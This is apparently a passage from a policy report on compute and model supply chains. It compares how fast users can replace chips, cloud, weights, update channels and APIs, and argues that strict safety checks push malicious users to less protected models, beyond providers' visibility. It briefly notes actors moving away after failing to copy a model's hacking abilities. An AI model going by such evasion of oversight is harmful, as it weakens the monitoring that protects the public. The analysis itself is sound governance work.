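
| Position | Time to find an adequate substitute | Time to find an equal one | What slows the user down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Years, and only for a country with its own chip industry | Probably beyond 2030 | Memory, lithography and software |
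| Cloud | Days for email; months for a large cluster | Months, if anyone has enough idle chips | Scarce chips, and software built for one provider |
| Model weights | Hours to download an open-weight model | Four to seven months for open models to catch up with the best closed ones | Waiting for someone else to publish |
| Update channels | No time at all, for software the user can run without updates | Often never, since only the maker can sign its firmware | Unrepaired security flaws |
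| Inference APIs | Minutes through a switching service | Minutes if a rival is as good; otherwise months | Few rivals at the frontier, and most of those under US law |

Leverage over chips lasts longest, and leverage over APIs is usually the briefest. But a government or developer has the most influence over how people use a new ability during the few months when an API provider has a model that nobody else can match.

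### Who leaves first

A safety standard enforced through a hub covers only the people who still use the hub. Suppose an API provider has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are malicious, and introduces a strict identity check. If 2% of the ordinary customers and 60% of the malicious ones leave, the provider keeps about 98% of its customers and nearly all of its market share, but the check now covers only 400 of the malicious customers.

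Some users have moved to less protected models, including Zhipu, which did so when it couldn't copy Fable's hacking abilities. Driving such users away can still be worthwhile if the alternative models are several months behind, because it delays them. Once those models catch up, the provider can no longer control these users or see what they are doing.

The same trade-off applies to governments. In May, before the rule on rented compute, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the US government might have left cloud access open on purpose, partly because it let officials see what Chinese companies were doing and preserved leverage for later. If those companies move to Huawei's chips in Chinese data centres, American officials will lose both that visibility and that leverage.

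A standard loses fewer users if rival providers apply it too and if it puts little burden on honest customers. Using the same hub for unrelated disputes is risky, because customers who leave over trade or foreign policy are no longer covered by its safety rules. A foreign hospital that switches to a downloaded model for fear of another sudden shutdown won't get the next classifier Anthropic adds to Claude, even though the hospital never objected to the classifier.
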